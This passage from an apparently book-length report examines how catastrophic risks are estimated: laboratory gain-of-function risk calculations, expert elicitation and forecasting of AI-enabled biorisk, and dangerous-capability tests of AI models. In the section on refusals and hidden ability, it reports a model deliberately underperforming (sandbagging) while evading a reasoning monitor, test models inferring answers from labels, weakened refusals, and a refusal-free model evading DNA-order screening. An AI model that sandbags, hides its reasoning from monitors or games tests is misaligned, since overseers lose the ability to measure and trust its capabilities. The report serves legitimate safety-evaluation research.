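Some accidents bypass every safeguard in the table. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff sent infectious material out of a containment laboratory, believing it was harmless or did not contain a dangerous strain, so the recipients had no reason to take special precautions. If such mistakes caused infections at only one-thousandth of the rate in their first calculation, with a 5% to 60% chance of spread, this route alone would carry about 40,000 times the total risk that Fouchier calculated.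 His figure of 33 billion years is therefore not a credible upper bound on the risk of the whole activity, even if his own laboratory was very safe.

Fouchier had better grounds for criticising the assumed death rate. The 60% figure came from confirmed human cases of H5N1, and mild cases often go unrecorded. His evidence from ferrets was weaker. None of the ferrets infected through the air had died, but Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that there were only six, and zero deaths among six animals is compatible with a death rate of up to 46%.

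His claim that ferret-adapted viruses would spread less well between people also weakened the case for making them because, if it was true, they would be a poor guide to which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave the example of experiments that produce a strain dangerous to humans only a quarter of the time. The pandemic risk would fall by three-quarters, but health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong viruses three times out of four.

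Another critic, Klotz (2015), contrasted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year with the 2 in 1,000 derived from CDC statistics. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answered that Klotz had not explained how to adjust the numbers for the safety measures in place. This is a fair criticism of Klotz, but anyone who offers an assurance has to supply evidence for the risk reductions it depends on. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may well be too high for the best laboratories, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the expected loss is still 2 to 1,400 lives per laboratory-year.

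### What Gryphon could and could not quantify

During the funding pause, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits more thoroughly. Gryphon took some of its methods from reactor safety. Its final report, *Risk & Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, appeared in April 2016 and lists the NRC's 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* in its bibliography.

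Gryphon presented its model to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US government advisory body, whose *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) describes the steps. Gryphon used fault trees to estimate how often accidents would infect someone outside containment. A second model simulated whether a local outbreak would die out or escape control, and a third estimated the worldwide toll. The analysts ran the calculations many times with different inputs to see how much the results varied.

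These models could compare the risks of different kinds of work. An infection was about a tenth as likely (range 0.07 to 0.15) in level 3 work on pandemic influenza as in level 2 work on seasonal influenza. The models could also estimate how much a modification would change the risk. In one example from *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande 2016), a modified seasonal strain was two to three times more likely to escape local control and might cause ten times as many deaths, so its risk was 20 to 30 times that of the original.

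NIH had also asked for the absolute risk of an accident. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain that they lacked the data to calculate it and gave a relative measure instead. Human error was the main source of risk, but they found only one set of measurements from biological laboratories, which covered animal bites. For other mistakes they used error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and apparently nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories it had.

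A model with such gaps can still compare risks accurately. If the true rate of human error is five times the borrowed rate, and this makes work with both the original and modified viruses five times as risky, the ratio between the two risks stays the same, but the model understates each risk by a factor of five.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless attributes an absolute figure to Gryphon, a yearly probability of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. The figure may come from a short chapter in Gryphon's final report called "Supporting an estimate of absolute risk". The upper end is 50 times the lower, and Ritterson and Casagrande's account gives little reason to treat the range as a measurement.

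Decision-makers also could not tell from the relative figures whether the work was acceptable. Casagrande asked whether it made sense to stop funding an experiment for increasing a small risk tenfold when researchers down the hall were studying natural strains that posed a greater risk. Without an agreed limit on risk, he said, decision-makers could use the figures to justify stronger precautions but not to decide whether the benefits outweighed the dangers.

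Deliberate acts were even harder to model. Gryphon calculated that if theft or sabotage secretly infected a member of the public only once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents. An assessment that covers only accidents could therefore miss about half the danger.

The total risk also depends on the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a paper from March 2026, reports that as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird influenza modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the combined chance of a pandemic would be roughly 0.1% to 2% a year.

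### US policy in 2026

Case-by-case review replaced the pause, under guidance that the White House issued in January 2017. The government tightened its position in 2025 with an executive order on biological research. On 20 July 2026, the White House science office approved a new policy, which replaces the 2024 oversight policy, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

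The US government's policy on high-risk life sciences research bans federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The definition of dangerous work covers seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy also restricts certain research abroad and, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), adds independent review of projects that may increase harm. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research.

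Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the American Society for Microbiology has warned that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks. Under a ban defined by outcomes, officials do not have to choose between Fouchier's probability estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's. But reviewers still have to predict how an experiment will change a virus, and the two sides disagreed about what the ferret experiments had produced even after they were published.

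## Expert estimates and forecasts

Often nobody has data for a step in a failure model, so analysts usually ask experts for an estimate. The Atomic Energy Commission did this in the 1950s when it polled experts on the odds of a reactor disaster. How reliable such an estimate is depends on how the analysts choose the experts, question them and combine their answers.

### Structured elicitation

In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, the median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would wipe out humanity by 2100. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* warns that the survey did not adjust for response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Also, no one had checked how good the participants were at estimating probabilities.

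Analysts use structured elicitation to reduce such problems. They define the event precisely enough for a stranger to tell later whether it happened. They recruit people with different kinds of relevant knowledge and ask each for a range as well as a best guess. They often ask for three values, which the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The experts usually answer alone at first, so that a senior colleague cannot sway the rest.

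In the Delphi method, experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own over several rounds. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* describes a Delphi study in which experts ranked hypothetical biological threats. They tended to worry most about naturally occurring pathogens, ahead of accidental or deliberate releases of such pathogens. Officials can use this kind of ranking to set priorities, but it contains no probability to compare with a risk limit.

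### Cooke's performance weights

The simplest way to combine probabilities is to take the median or the average, which treats every expert as equally good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which the analyst, but not the experts, knows the answers.

Suppose three engineers each give 5%, 50% and 95% values for 20 such questions. For a well-calibrated engineer, about one true answer should fall below the 5% value, nine between the 5% and 50% values, nine between the 50% and 95% values, and one above the 95% value. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get a weight, and gives no weight to anyone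 whose calibration score is below a cutoff, here 0.05. The engineers also estimate the chance that a plant will have more than ten leaks next year.

| Engineer | True answers below, in the lower part, in the upper part and above | Calibration | Information | Share of weight | Chance of more than ten leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 61% | 1% |
| B | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0% | 10% |
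| C | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 2.0 | 39% | 4% |

Equal weights would give a 5% chance of more than ten leaks. Cooke's weights give

0.61 × 1% + 0.39 × 4% ≈ 2.2%

Engineer B gave the narrowest ranges, but 9 of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when only about 2 should have. The method works well for detecting overconfidence this severe, but it is less reliable for finer distinctions, since A's calibration score is three times C's because of only two answers. It also assumes that someone who does well on the test questions will do well on the question that matters.

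### How often experts' ranges miss

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined repeated measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and found that physicists' published error bars consistently understated the actual errors. This happened even though later, more accurate measurements showed physicists how far off they had been.

A 98% range should miss the true value 2% of the time. For 306 estimates of particle properties, the ranges missed 7% of the time. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share of misses ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. The main difficulty is systematic error, in which a flaw in the equipment or theory shifts every reading the same way. Repeating the measurement does not reveal this error, so physicists have to judge how large it might be.

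Psychologists have found similar overconfidence in many other groups. Weather forecasters are a well-known exception, probably because they give probabilities every day and soon learn what happened.

Overconfidence matters most for extreme outcomes. Shlyakhter (1994) compared old physical measurements, population projections and US energy projections with later values, and described the large errors with an exponential curve, which falls much more slowly than the usual bell curve. Under a bell curve, the true value lies more than five standard deviations from the estimate about once in 1.7 million cases. Under an exponential curve, e^-x, the figure is about once in 150. An analyst who uses a bell curve when the errors follow an exponential one can therefore understate the chance of an extreme result more than 10,000-fold, even while being nearly right about ordinary results.

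### Common events and rare ones

A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that an expert can estimate tiny probabilities well. Suppose an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and none of them happens. By the 3/N rule, this record is compatible with an average chance of 3%, thirty times the expert's estimate. Confirming the 0.1% would take about 3,000 such questions.

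Common scoring rules also give nearly the same score to forecasts of 0.1% and 1% when the event doesn't happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event that doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, both almost perfect. A 60% forecast of an event that does happen scores 0.16, which affects a forecaster's total as much as saying 1% instead of 0.1% on about 1,600 events that don't happen.

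*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past provides little information. It also mentions a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. The outcome of a single five-year period could not show whether 50% was a good estimate.

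The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 showed that careful people's estimates of catastrophic risk can remain far apart. Half of its 170 participants were subject experts and half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 0.8% and 0.01%, a 100-fold difference on extinction.

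*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, while accepting that they may be wrong. These forecasts may well be the best available, but only 14 biorisk experts completed the initial survey, and the questions about pathogens were not part of the main tournament.

### The 2025 study of AI and biological risk

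In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how particular abilities in AI models would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study. Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

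For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering-biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. Participants estimated the chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached a stated capability.

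| Scenario | Experts' median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar figures. The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, and matching the best team on it raised the experts' median fivefold. The safeguards in the last row were protections against jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's restrictions), a requirement to keep frontier models proprietary, and laws requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

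The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25% above it. Williams and colleagues give the 0.4% in their abstract but not the 1.25%, so a reader could easily conclude that safeguards had cut the risk from 1.5%. The experts' estimates imply that, starting from 1.25%, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline if governments and companies adopted them. The study did not test whether the safeguards work.

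The panel was badly wrong about timing. The median participant expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. The two organisations thought AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

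This error undermines any assurance that depends on a capability being years away, because these participants misjudged the date by at least five years on a clearly defined test in the experts' own field. It does not show whether the 1.5% is too high or too low.

### Scoring forecasts against a laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit, was running a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with the internet alone and some with AI models from mid-2025 as well. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey, reported in 2026 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, included questions about what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

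| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help novices, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result, mainly because they expected novices to do well even without AI. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI were 10 percentage points apart, compared with 8 for the superforecasters, so the groups differed little in how much they expected AI to help. People who do a task every day may forget how hard it is for beginners, but there were so few virologists that chance could explain part of the gap.

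The participants also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

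These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2025 study. The participants first answered several months after o3 had matched the best virology team, so their baseline should have been near 1.5% if the earlier conditional forecast still held, but it was 0.3%. The panels were different, and the second may have expected safeguards to hold or considered the test weaker evidence of danger. In either case, the fact that AI has met the condition is not enough reason to quote 1.5% as the current risk.

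Parry and colleagues also ranked participants by their scores on 12 questions with known outcomes, an approach similar to Cooke's method. The top 15 consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% at first and 0.10% after they learned the results. This is only modest evidence for the lower figures, because predicting novices' laboratory results is a different skill from predicting epidemics.

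### Who should be on the panel

Experts who work on a technology may lose money, reputation or years of research if regulators restrict it. Kent objected that theoretical physicists and administrators at Brookhaven had in effect decided what risk of destroying the Earth was acceptable. He thought this should not depend on the personal standards of scientists chosen by the people who run the experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the decision.

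*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) draws on economics and psychology to argue that agency scientists tend to misjudge the risks of their own work. Johnson points out that US regulators often act against a private company over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, yet the Department of Energy started its collider when the upper bound on the chance of destroying the Earth, under one model, was 1 in 10,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the actual risk may have been lower than that bound, but it does show that an agency can apply a looser standard to itself than regulators apply to others.

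Leaving out insiders also causes problems. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* says that studies of AI and biology are not always informed by true experts in either field, who would know the limits of the models and the data. Outsiders can also misjudge a mechanism, as Percy Bridgman did when he feared that a bomb might ignite the sea, although his question was worth answering.

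Almost no one is an expert in both AI and biology. Most of the virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* did not know the methods used to test AI models for dangerous abilities. They had firmer views on biological evidence, and most said that only laboratory data could show that a model could design a new pathogen. AI developers face the same gap in expertise when they choose the small expert panels that help them assess weapons risks.

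Kent's objection and the case for insiders are easier to reconcile if the panel's tasks are separated. The panel needs insiders to explain how the harm would happen and which conditions the conclusion depends on. But insiders have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, and their probability estimates should face the same tests as anyone else's.

### Agreement and independent confirmation

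When many experts agree, it is tempting to treat each as a separate witness. But they may have read the same papers, trained in the same laboratories or used the same model, in which case they can share a mistake. If n equally reliable experts make errors with an average correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. For 46 experts with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of experts would be worth no more than two independent ones.

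A confidence interval around a panel's median indicates how much the median might change if analysts recruited another group of similar people. Those people would probably share the first group's blind spots, so the interval does not account for errors caused by them.

Righetti built a model of epidemics started by individuals or groups of up to five people. He estimated that AI with certain hypothetical abilities would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people from 0.15% to 1.0%, if nobody added safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is a useful check on his judgement, but they were estimating the parameters of his model, so they could easily have missed whatever it left out.

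Righetti co-wrote the 2025 study, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run his survey, so the study's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is not fully independent support. Participants in the Active Site study moved closer together after seeing one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so the laboratory evidence can explain only part of their new agreement.

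## Tests of what an AI model can do

The panels that forecast AI's effect on epidemics had to guess how capable future models would be. Once a model exists, its developer can test it. If the model fails at tasks an attacker would need help with, the developer can make an inability argument.

### From a harm scenario to a test score

Developers have often relied on inability arguments without writing out the steps. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out the steps of an inability argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their template is part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

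The developer first lists harm scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in the computer systems of critical national infrastructure. Developers can concentrate on the easiest scenarios because, as UK AISI explains, a model that cannot carry those out very likely cannot carry out harder ones.

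The developer then works out which steps the model would have to help with, which in this example are finding a flaw and exploiting it, and chooses proxy tasks for them. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Evaluators also need to know how well people of different skill levels do on these tasks so that they can set a limit. In the example, the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

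Finally, evaluators run the tests with full elicitation, which means they try to draw out the model's best performance. They use many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and may train it further on similar tasks. For the most serious scenarios, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to continue until more effort brings little improvement.

Each inference can break, and the template includes a list of ways this could happen.

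| Inference | How it can break |
|---|---|
| The listed scenarios cover the danger | Attackers invent a new kind of attack, or governments keep known methods secret |
| The proxy tasks represent the real steps | Commercial pressure leads evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly, or separate tasks miss how skills combine |
| The limit matches a dangerous level of skill | Volunteers in the comparison group are less determined than real attackers |
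| The score reflects the model's full ability | Evaluators make too little effort, attackers have better training data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

To handle new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring the model after release and taking it offline if necessary. They acknowledge that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, and that nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

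The template treats every claim as either true or false. If a developer were 90% sure of each of the four inferences, and errors in them were independent, it could be only about 66% sure of the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied an existing assurance method to a cyber inability argument and found it challenging to put actual numbers on confidence.

The capture-the-flag tasks soon became too easy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has retired its internal set because its models scored too close to the maximum for the tasks to measure differences in ability. OpenAI judged that Astra, its flagship model, meets its highest threshold for cyber capability, so it can no longer make an inability argument about cyberattacks for Astra. Test results in biology are harder to interpret.

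### Why failure is more informative than success

A model's failure on a test is reassuring if the task is necessary for the attack and no harder than the real step. For example, an attack might have five steps, the third of which the attacker cannot do without help. If the model can't help with that step, the attack fails there, however useful the model is for the others. Even if it can help, the attacker still has to complete the other four steps.

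An easy test makes the difference larger. For example, 99% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless models might pass such a test. Someone who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless should then lower the probability of danger from 50% to 3% if the model fails, but raise it only to 59% if it passes.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider a poor score on published biology tests a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a good score "highly ambiguous". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the best models approach or exceed expert performance on a range of tests related to biological and chemical weapons, but that evidence of real-world help is mixed. To turn a correct answer into a weapon, someone must understand it, carry it out with real materials and notice when something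 goes wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that test scores do not establish "end-to-end experimental capability". Trials comparing people with and without a model give more direct evidence of whether it helps in practice.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio helped create, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It covers methods that could have harmful uses but, according to SecureBio, leaves out overtly hazardous material. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

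Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1%. They had internet access, and Ho and Berg note that the questions were in the virologists' own areas of expertise. The average seems low partly because the scoring is strict. If a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly 78% of the time, they will get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78^6). With 91% accuracy per statement, the score rises to about 57%, close to the score of the best models in 2026.

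| Model | Tested by | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Mid-2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | September 2026 | 57.8% |

GPT-5.5 had already outscored every expert who took the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the figure for Sol. SecureBio's result for Astra excludes questions the model refused to answer and was the highest SecureBio had seen. OpenAI also gives a figure of 63.1%, which counts every refusal as correct.

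The differences between these models are small. A score near 55% on 322 questions has a margin of error of about five percentage points, because a different set of similar questions would give a somewhat different score. SecureBio reports a margin of only 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, which can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same questions. The models' lead over the experts is far too large to come from chance variation in the questions.

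Astra did worse on ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about errors introduced into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg considered the original multiple-choice version less challenging than the VCT, but OpenAI made it harder by requiring written answers. Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI's benchmark was 54%, the score of a strong expert among 19 scientists with doctorates.

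A developer that had used only ProtocolQA might have concluded that Astra could not troubleshoot experiments as well as a good scientist, but the VCT suggests that it could. The tests have different formats, so the comparison is imperfect. The results still give reason to doubt that a model which fails one apparently easy task will fail all the harder ones. The cyber template relies on that assumption when it concentrates on the easiest scenarios.

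### What saturation does to the argument

Ho and Berg found that by June 2025, two of the three public biology tests that developers used most were largely saturated. One was LAB-Bench, a set of general research tasks that includes the original ProtocolQA. The other was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests hazardous knowledge with questions like those in a science quiz. The third test, the VCT, was not largely saturated. In early 2023, models had mostly scored below experts on tests of this kind. OpenAI now thinks two of its own troubleshooting tests may also be saturated and is considering retiring them.

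A developer cannot base an inability argument on a test that its model passes. But passing is only weak evidence that the model enables an attack. The usual response is to write a harder test. However, the harder a task is, the less likely an attacker is to need to do it, so a model's failure is less reassuring.

OpenAI gave Astra four tests of advanced biological design, which measure how well a model predicts results such as the effect of small changes to a protein. At least three of the tests were based on unpublished experimental data that the model was unlikely to have seen. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the company's highest level of biological capability. OpenAI based the thresholds partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that setting them was difficult. An attacker who wanted to copy a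 known pathogen might not need such predictions, so Astra's failures are weak evidence about that danger.

Unpublished data are also scarce. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built the test from only 21 unpublished results, supplied by seven academics, so luck can affect the score considerably.

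### Expert red-teaming and agent tasks

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and follow up on its answers, looking for dangerous knowledge or a willingness to share it. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours doing this with two early versions of GPT-5.5. The model mostly kept to general concepts and withheld practical details, although it sometimes refused less firmly when given an innocent-sounding reason for a request. When given a research aim and a set of samples, it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study the scientists knew of.

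SecureBio thought this caution probably limited how much the model helped novices, but experienced people might still benefit. Red-teamers can find abilities that a fixed list of questions would miss, but their conclusions depend on the judgement of a few people who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A novice cannot reliably do either, so a virologist's useful conversation with a model is weak evidence that the model would help a novice.

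Agent tasks test whether a model can complete a long piece of work by itself. The model receives a goal and software tools, then plans, runs programs and corrects its mistakes. In one SecureBio test, the model reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and has to rebuild it. A version of Astra that does not refuse requests reached 83% of the published performance across six such tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

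These tasks resemble real research more closely than multiple-choice questions do, but they take place on a computer. An agent that rebuilds a piece of software gets an error message when it makes a mistake, whereas someone whose cell culture dies may have no idea why. The GPT-6.2 tests that Turner describes include a laboratory workflow, but only a simulated one.

### Refusals and hidden ability

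A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test because it refuses questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI has a test of 60 questions about the kind of laboratory knowledge that people usually pick up through experience. Astra scored 63%, well below the expert benchmark of 80%, but it scored 90% when refusals were counted as correct. The difference is equivalent to 16 refused questions, and leaving those out gives a score of about 86%. The model appears to fall short of the benchmark only when refusals are counted as wrong answers.

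An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, since users may find a way around them and a thief who copied the model could remove them. Developers so give evaluators access with the filters switched off, and sometimes a "helpful-only" version that has no learned refusals. SecureBio, for example, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could design DNA orders that evade commercial suppliers' screening systems. The safeguarded version refused, while the version without refusals got the highest score so far, although SecureBio thought its approach would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice.

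Even with refusals removed, a test may miss some of what a model can do. Evaluators have limited time and money; SecureBio, for example, had one week with GPT-5.5. If a model succeeds at a task on average once in 100 attempts, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. A user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, though a success helps only if the user can recognize it. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what its models might do with different prompts, more training or more time.

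A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do this. In 2026 OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning detected the sandbagging on fewer than 11% of the affected questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging. These experiments show that Astra can underperform when instructed to, but they are not evidence that it held back on the biology tests.

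A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. Clues in the test can also distort the score. OpenAI is retiring a protein test in which one of five candidates is correct, partly because some trial versions of its models inferred from a label in the test software that there was only one right answer. The finished Astra scored 0% on the same test, even without refusals. Picking one candidate at random should succeed about 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects Astra's approach to the task as well as its knowledge.

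Further training on similar tasks is one of the better ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities. It can still fail if the training examples are poor, and Goemans and colleagues point out that a hostile government might have better ones. They recommend setting the limit well below the dangerous level, which gives the inability argument a safety margin that shrinks as models improve.

### Critiques from Epoch AI and RAND

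Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined what eight AI companies had published. They found no published information about biological tests from four of the companies. The other four companies' tests hardly covered two obstacles that sceptics emphasise, namely physical skills that people learn only by practice and access to a well-equipped laboratory.

Ho and Berg also replied to the sceptics that virologists do not seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories, and that tests of these obstacles would be expensive to repeat for every new model. They concluded that the existing results were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that the possibility was hard to rule out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified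 in strengthening its safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, because high scores alone are not strong evidence of danger, but the models no longer had the low scores that would have supported a claim of safety.

Brent and McKelvey of RAND (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessments have made models look safer than they are. They blame inadequate tests and too much faith in tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) as a barrier. As a counterexample, they describe a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and report that all gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. In their view, models can already guide a motivated user in developing a biological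 weapon.

The Norwegian case shows that tacit knowledge does not stop everyone. But it is one success among an unknown number of attempts, and it involved explosives and no AI model. The conversations are stronger evidence of what information models can provide than of what users can do, because a specialist can steer a model towards the right answer and recognise it. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI did no better than those without. A later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models had often given the novices incorrect advice. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that tacit knowledge is not the only barrier, but it is also evidence against the idea that models from that period could reliably guide a beginner.

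### What a reader needs in order to check a result

Outsiders can judge a test only if the developer describes it properly. Ho and Berg point out that in one trial, Anthropic reported an average score of 25% for people using the internet alone and a danger threshold of five times that, or 125%. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether anyone could reach the threshold.

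McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. Reviewers give a report a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria.

To check a claim that a model cannot do something, a reader needs to know which score would have counted against the claim and whether the developer chose that score before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them, and further tests would be needed.

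The reader also needs to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active and how hard they tried to elicit its best performance. The number of questions and repeated runs indicates how much luck could have affected the score. A comparison with "experts" means little unless the reader knows who they were, how the developer recruited them and whether they took the same test as the model. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state what evidence would change their conclusion and how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release.

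A developer can describe a poor test in full, so a high STREAM score does not mean that the test was good or that the model is safe. Some details of a test would help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the published report.

### Nuclear tests and classified knowledge

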